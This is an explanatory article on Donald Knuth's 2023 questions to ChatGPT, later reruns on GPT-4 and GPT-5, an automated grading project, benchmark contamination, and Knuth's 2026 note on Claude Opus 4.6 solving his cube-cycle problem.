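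The same steps can help models avoid forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain banned words, as in the party game Taboo. With reasoning on, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b never used a banned word, though it sometimes used a related form. With reasoning off, it succeeded 72.2 percent of the time. But reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, whether strings were palindromes. After seeing four examples, it was right 95.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 88.6 percent with it.

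### A recipe, a cipher and an invented word

Question 15 was a request for a recipe with blueberries, granola and wonton skin. ChatGPT suggested pressing 24 wonton skins into muffin tins and filling them with honey, cream cheese and the other ingredients. The quantities are sensible, since the half cup of honey and cream cheese comes to exactly one teaspoon per skin. The timing is less convincing, because the skins bake until golden brown and then go back in the oven for just as long. Knuth asked "Do we dare try this?" and praised ChatGPT's grasp of "this particular literary genre". He was judging the recipe as writing, and did not say that anyone cooked it.

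For question 17, Knuth wanted a question in the "dancing men font". In Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes story "The Adventure of the Dancing Men", each stick figure stands for a letter. ChatGPT replied that it could not produce the font and instead asked for the probability of guessing a message in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so anyone who knows the shift can decode the message. Knuth found the answer weak and the question meaningless, but gave ChatGPT credit for recognizing the link to ciphers and for replying with a question.

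Models can still make mistakes when they use such a cipher. When Hou and colleagues had models encode and decode texts in Caesar cipher and Morse code, GPT-5 got the whole text right only 40 percent of the time, although its answers were usually very close.

"Optimystic" in question 5 was a pun. ChatGPT answered that it was not a recognized English word and might be a misspelling of "optimistic". Knuth thought this was pretty good, but that ChatGPT should have guessed a mystic who is an optimist. The question contained a clue, since "an optimystic" has to be a noun and "optimistic" is an adjective. Tokenization may also have obscured the pun, if it split "mystic" across tokens.

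### Two pairs of questions

ChatGPT's answers to questions 1 and 2, about what Knuth and Wolfram say to each other, differ more in content than in structure, though Knuth found them very different. Both contain a statement that ChatGPT knew of no such conversation, a paragraph about each man, and a closing remark about their possible views. Jessime (2023) put question 1 to the newer model in *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4*, and it also declined to answer.

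The first answer described Knuth's and Wolfram's careers. Knuth found little wrong with it, except that it credited him only with "significant contributions" to TeX, his own program. The second answer covered their opinions of AI and no longer mentioned that Wolfram was a physicist or was connected with Mathematica. It also included an unsourced claim that Knuth had expressed some skepticism about human-level AI.

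The answers to questions 19 and 20, on the most beautiful and the ugliest algorithm, repeat each other more obviously. Both begin "As an AI language model" and continue with "However, there are some algorithms that are". Knuth noticed similar boilerplate in the answers to questions 2, 17 and 18.

ChatGPT gave Quicksort as its example of beauty. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. Knuth accepted the choice and enjoyed the phrase "elegance, efficiency, and effectiveness", but he objected to ChatGPT's remark that the method can be adapted to linked lists, writing that "Quicksort on linked lists is dumb".

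Quicksort works on linked lists, but it loses most of its advantages. In an array, a program can jump straight to any position, and Quicksort sorts by swapping items without needing a second array. In a simple linked list, each item stores only the location of the next one, so a program has to walk through half the list to use the middle item as a pivot. If it uses the first item instead and the list is already sorted, Quicksort makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million items. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most about 20 million. Its main drawback on arrays is the extra storage it usually needs, but on a linked list it avoids this by changing the links.

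ChatGPT chose the brute-force search for primes, which tries every possible divisor, as its example of an ugly algorithm. It then named two better methods, the Sieve of Eratosthenes and the Miller–Rabin test, as if they did the same job. Knuth called this "surface-only understanding of buzzwords" and asked whether the aim was to generate all the primes or to test one number.

The sieve lists every prime up to a limit by crossing out the multiples of each prime it finds. Miller–Rabin checks a single number with random trials, and a composite number passes each trial at most a quarter of the time. For a 100-digit number, 20 trials take a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, and a composite number has less than one chance in a trillion of passing them all. The basic sieve would need a list of every number up to that size, which no computer could store.

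## Knuth's verdict, the public reaction and later models

### What Knuth concluded

After reading all twenty answers, Knuth told Wolfram that they were "extremely impressive responses, sometimes astonishingly so". He was first struck by the writing, which he said was "way better than 99% of copy that people actually write". He thought it did not read like the output of a Markov model, an older kind of text generator that typically chooses each word based only on the last few. He noticed some lapses, which he thought were typical of any large system.

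ChatGPT's good prose made its errors worse by hiding them. Knuth said the botched answer about binomial coefficients was "all expressed in marvelous English prose", and he called the one about Churchill "apparently well accomplished yet fake".

Knuth did not grade the answers, but by a rough count based on his comments, seven were good (1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14 and 15), seven were bad (3, 6, 10, 16, 17, 18 and 20) and six were mixed (2, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 19). Another reader might classify two or three differently. Five of the seven bad answers were to factual questions, which made up nine of the twenty. The count measures Knuth's reactions, which don't always match the accuracy of the answers. For example, the answer to question 7 counts as good even though ChatGPT's story about a solar calculator was almost certainly untrue.

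Knuth was gloomier about the consequences. He wrote that Gary Marcus's column in the April issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, "brilliantly describes the terrifying consequences of these developments". Marcus is a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models. Knuth did not list the consequences himself, but he had just read about one, the false accusation against Jonathan Turley.

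He also noted that science fiction novelists had written for decades about the "singularity", a time when superintelligent machines exist. As far as he knew, none had realized that an earlier stage would almost surely come first, in which millions of people can use machines that are "0.01% intelligent (say)" at essentially no cost. He used the percentage as a figure of speech to make the point that weak machines can matter a great deal if everybody has one.

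Knuth then left the subject to others. He wanted to spend his time on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy", and hoped Wolfram would do the same. In a postscript he asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients, since the topic of ChatGPT was "emphatically not for me".

### The hexadecimal question

Knuth returned to the subject within a month, when Wolfram gave GPT-4 his question about converting the string "2b" into 43. In the Wolfram Language, a programmer can type that number in hexadecimal (base 16) as `16^^2b`. The b stands for 11, so the value is 2 × 16 + 11. But `^^` is notation for typing a number, so it can't take a variable. Wolfram himself suggested `FromDigits["2b", 16]`.

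GPT-4 wrote:

`foo[x_String] := ToExpression["16^^" <> x]`

The symbol `<>` joins two strings to give "16^^2b", which `ToExpression` then evaluates as code. Knuth was impressed that GPT-4 "even knew somehow" which language he meant, although his question contained two strong clues, `foo[x_]` and `16^^2b`. Wolfram's version is safer for general use, because `ToExpression` will run any code the string contains. But GPT-4 had answered Knuth's question, and anyone with Mathematica could check the answer in seconds.

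### The reaction online

The Hacker News discussion of Knuth's page on 20 May 2023 drew 927 points and 626 comments, according to *Don Knuth on ChatGPT (07 April 2023)*, an August 2025 Hacker News thread about the same page. Willison (2023) quoted a passage about novelists and trustworthy concepts that day without comment. A user called briankung (2023) posted a table that set each of ChatGPT's answers beside Knuth's remarks.

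Many readers complained mainly about the choice of model. In the later thread, a user called krackers still complained that the student "didn't even bother to use gpt-4". The experiment was slightly out of date as a measure of the best AI available in April 2023, but the student had used the version that most people had.

Another user, bigyabai, replied that the older model's exaggerated faults made the exchange more interesting, since Knuth would have had little to say about twenty good answers. The programmer behind the *Knuth Optimystic Benchmark*, a website that reran the questions, also thought at first that Knuth should have used GPT-4, but while building the site came to see the questions and Knuth's reactions as "the important bits". This is a good reply to the criticism, because rerunning the questions on a better model would not reproduce Knuth's comments.

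### The same questions for GPT-4

Jessime put all twenty questions to GPT-4 in May 2023. The table compares the results with Knuth's complaints about the original answers. The verdicts in the last column are not Knuth's.

| No. | Knuth's complaint | GPT-4's answer | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wrong about what Mathematica returns | Gives the correct output, 1, but explains it badly | Partly |
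| 4 | Omits Brahms, Cooper and the AI completion | Includes Cooper and the AI completion | Mostly |
| 5 | Misses the pun | Combines "optimist" and "mystic" | Yes |
| 6 | Kagoshima is too far north | Replies that it cannot happen in Japan | Yes |
| 9 | Misreads "ballet" and "themes" | Misreads both again | No |
| 10 | Invents the chapters of *The Haj* | Gives 8 chapters instead of 77 | No |
| 11 | Neither a sonnet nor a haiku | Four correct haiku, no sonnet | Partly |
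| 12 | Three of eight words have the wrong length | One of seven does | No |
| 13 | Uses "the" in four paragraphs | Never uses "the" | Yes |
| 16 | Fabricates a letter by Churchill | Attributes a different remark to him | No |
| 17 | Asks a meaningless question | Describes "Where is Watson?" figure by figure | Mostly |
| 18 | Doesn't know that markets close on Saturday | Mentions that they normally do | Yes |
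| 19 | Recommends Quicksort for linked lists | Names Quicksort and four others, without linked lists | Yes |
| 20 | Confuses listing primes with testing one | Names no algorithm | No |

GPT-4 also credited Knuth with creating TeX, which resolves his one objection to answer 1. The clearest improvement was in the essay. GPT-4 wrote 216 words without "the". At the rate ChatGPT used the word in its last four paragraphs, an essay of that length would avoid it by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. Avoiding the word led to some stiff phrasing, such as "digital revolution introduced revolutionary tools". GPT-4's sentence of five-letter words was "Every night Henry reads about magic spells", which fails only because "spells" has six letters.

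Some of the better answers contain new mistakes. On question 6, GPT-4 added that the sun is never overhead in Japan, which is wrong for Okinotorishima. On question 3, it attributed the value 1 to letting both arguments approach −1 independently, when they have to move together. It answered question 14 with "Me and my friends don't needs no help doing our homeworks" and listed three errors, but missed a fourth, the double negative.

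GPT-4 improved least on fabrication. Its chapter count for *The Haj* was even further from the truth than ChatGPT's, though it added a warning that editions may differ and did not invent a table of contents. On question 16, GPT-4 first wrote that no detailed remarks by Churchill about Turing were on record, then wrote that Churchill was known to have said Turing made "the single biggest contribution to Allied victory". Knuth knew of no evidence that Churchill even remembered Turing.

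Jessime, like Knuth, got only one answer to each question. But GPT-4's stated training cutoff was September 2021, more than a year and a half before Knuth wrote the questions, so unlike the models in later reruns, it could hardly have learned the answers from his page.

### Automatic grading

The *Optimystic* project, named after question 5, aimed to put Knuth's questions to the latest model every day. Its program asks the questions in order, including all earlier questions and answers each time to imitate a single conversation with ChatGPT. It then sends each new answer to GPT-4 with Knuth's full page, and GPT-4 marks the answer pass or fail based on Knuth's critique. Because the page takes up much of the text that GPT-4 could process at once, the program makes a separate grading request for each question.

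According to the project's description, asking GPT-4 to grade its own answers "isn't ideal". A model that makes a factual error when it writes an answer may well miss the same error when it grades one. The grader can check answers about *The Haj* against the real chapter counts on Knuth's page, but the page is less useful for catching a new fabrication that Knuth never saw.

Results also changed from pass to fail between runs. This could come from a different answer, a different judgment of a similar answer, or both. Suppose that five of the twenty questions are borderline, each with an even chance of passing on any run. Two runs of the same unchanged model would then differ by two or more points about a third of the time, so a two-point gain would be very little evidence that the model had improved.

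Knuth was commenting on particular answers, and his comments do not always work as a marking scheme. His page does not include the correct answer to question 6, "nowhere". On question 3, a grader who followed him strictly would fail an answer that explained both conventions fairly. He praised the sentence that was supposed to contain only five-letter words while noting that it broke the rule, so a grader could justify either passing or failing it.

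### Contamination and GPT-5

Knuth's page now contains the answers to many of his questions. A model trained on it could learn the number of chapters in *The Haj*, the pun in "optimystic" and why the NASDAQ won't rise on a Saturday. A model with web access can look them up. The page could also mislead a model, since it prints ChatGPT's false answers in full.

In the August 2025 thread on Hacker News, one user posted GPT-5's answers to all twenty questions and acknowledged that asking them one at a time might have worked better. Another summed up the results as "some contamination, some better answers" and was surprised that GPT-5 still failed to write a sentence of five-letter words. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with "Every quiet mouse crept under thick brown boxes." A commenter who attributed such failures to tokens offered "Every night, dreams swirl swiftly" as a correct example, and was told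 "you must be a bot" because "dreams" has six letters and "swiftly" has seven.

These are anecdotes from single attempts, but they are consistent with contamination. Publishing the number of chapters in a novel gives a model the answer, while publishing a rule about word length does much less to help it follow the rule. One commenter pointed out that people can always ask original questions. Asking about a different novel, or for six-letter words, would help distinguish memory from ability.

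Opinions about the models' progress varied widely. One user rarely saw obvious errors any more, and another asked whether subtle ones were going unnoticed. A third recalled that many people had taken Marcus more seriously in 2023, before several of his short-term predictions failed. Someone else wanted an update from Knuth.

### Claude's Cycles

In *Claude's Cycles*, a note dated 28 February 2026, Knuth (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem of his. The note, which begins "Shock! Shock!", does not revisit his 2023 questions.

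The problem concerns a cube-shaped grid with *m* points along each edge, or $m^3$ points in all. Three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, give each point's position. Three one-way arcs leave each point, one for each number, and each arc raises its number by 1, or returns it to 0 from *m* − 1. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route that visits every point exactly once. Knuth wanted a general way to divide all $3m^3$ arcs into three such cycles for every *m* above 2.

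At each point, the three cycles must leave by different arcs, which they can do in six ways. Even for *m* = 3 that gives $6^{27}$ combinations, or about a billion trillion. Knuth had solved this smallest case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to record its progress after every program it ran. Claude's first attempts, with simple formulas and brute-force search, failed. Its 15th introduced a useful way to organize the grid, by sorting the points into layers according to $s = (i+j+k) \bmod m$. Every arc leads from one layer to the next. Random searches then found solutions for particular grids but no pattern. The 27th attempt produced three Hamiltonian cycles for every *m* from 3 to 9, but they clashed at a few points, and the 29th showed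 that this approach could not work. Claude then went back to a solution from its 20th attempt and found that the choice in each layer depended on just one coordinate. The 31st attempt, about an hour after the start, turned this into a general rule:

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 1 raises | Cycle 2 raises | Cycle 3 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | *j* = *m* − 1 | *i* | *j* | *k* |
| *s* = 0 | otherwise | *k* | *j* | *i* |
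| 0 < *s* < *m* − 1 | *i* = *m* − 1 | *k* | *i* | *j* |
| 0 < *s* < *m* − 1 | otherwise | *j* | *i* | *k* |
| *s* = *m* − 1 | *i* = 0 | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| *s* = *m* − 1 | otherwise | *j* | *k* | *i* |

Claude checked the rule for five odd values of *m*, and Stappers checked it for all odd values from 3 to 101. These checks didn't prove the rule for every odd *m*, so Knuth wrote a proof. The first cycle changes *i* only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1, so he had to show that it visits all $m^2$ points with one value of *i* before moving to the next. While *i* is 0, *k* increases by 2 modulo *m* each time the cycle returns to layer 0. With *m* = 5, *k* takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, which are all the possible values. The argument fails for even *m* because steps of 2 would reach only half the values. Knuth used similar reasoning for the rest of the proof. He also showed that exactly 760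 rules of this general type work for all odd *m*, and found none nicer than Claude's.

During the session, Stappers had to restart Claude after random errors, lost some search results, and kept reminding it to document its work. When he asked it to continue with even values of *m*, it got stuck and eventually could not write and run its programs correctly. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to find a construction for even *m* of 8 or more, and then GPT-5.4 Pro to write a 14-page proof, which he did not edit. Knuth called the proof "apparently flawless". The odd case has stronger support because Kim Morrison translated Knuth's proof of it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

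Some accounts exaggerated the problem's age. The title of logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) is wrong, as is the description "open for years" in the slides *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026). Knuth had been working on the problem for "several weeks", after it came up while he was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. Schiele's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* (2026) correctly gives the time as weeks. The impossibility proof Knuth cites for *m* = 2 dates from 1982, but that is a different result.

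A commenter in Hacker News' *Claude's Cycles [pdf]* said that Knuth's opening was mislading because Claude had only generated examples and Knuth had generalized them. This understates Claude's contribution, since its program already contained a rule that works for every odd *m*. The commenter was right that Claude had not proved the rule, and that people did essential work before and after.

Knuth wrote that he would have to "revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days", a sentence that Willison (2026) quoted on 3 March. Knuth did not specify which opinions. In his note he praised "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" but did not return to the invented facts that had troubled him in 2023. The two tasks also differ, because Claude could run a program to test each idea about the grid and discard the bad ones, whereas ChatGPT had no means of checking the chapters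 of *The Haj*.

Knuth still wanted to stay out of the subject. The 2 March version has no closing message, but by 6 March he had added several readers' results and a request not to send him any more. He asked readers to work with one another "without putting me into the loop", and the 16 March revision keeps that request. He explained that he had to get back to his book, which would soon contain stories he was better qualified to tell than stories about language models.
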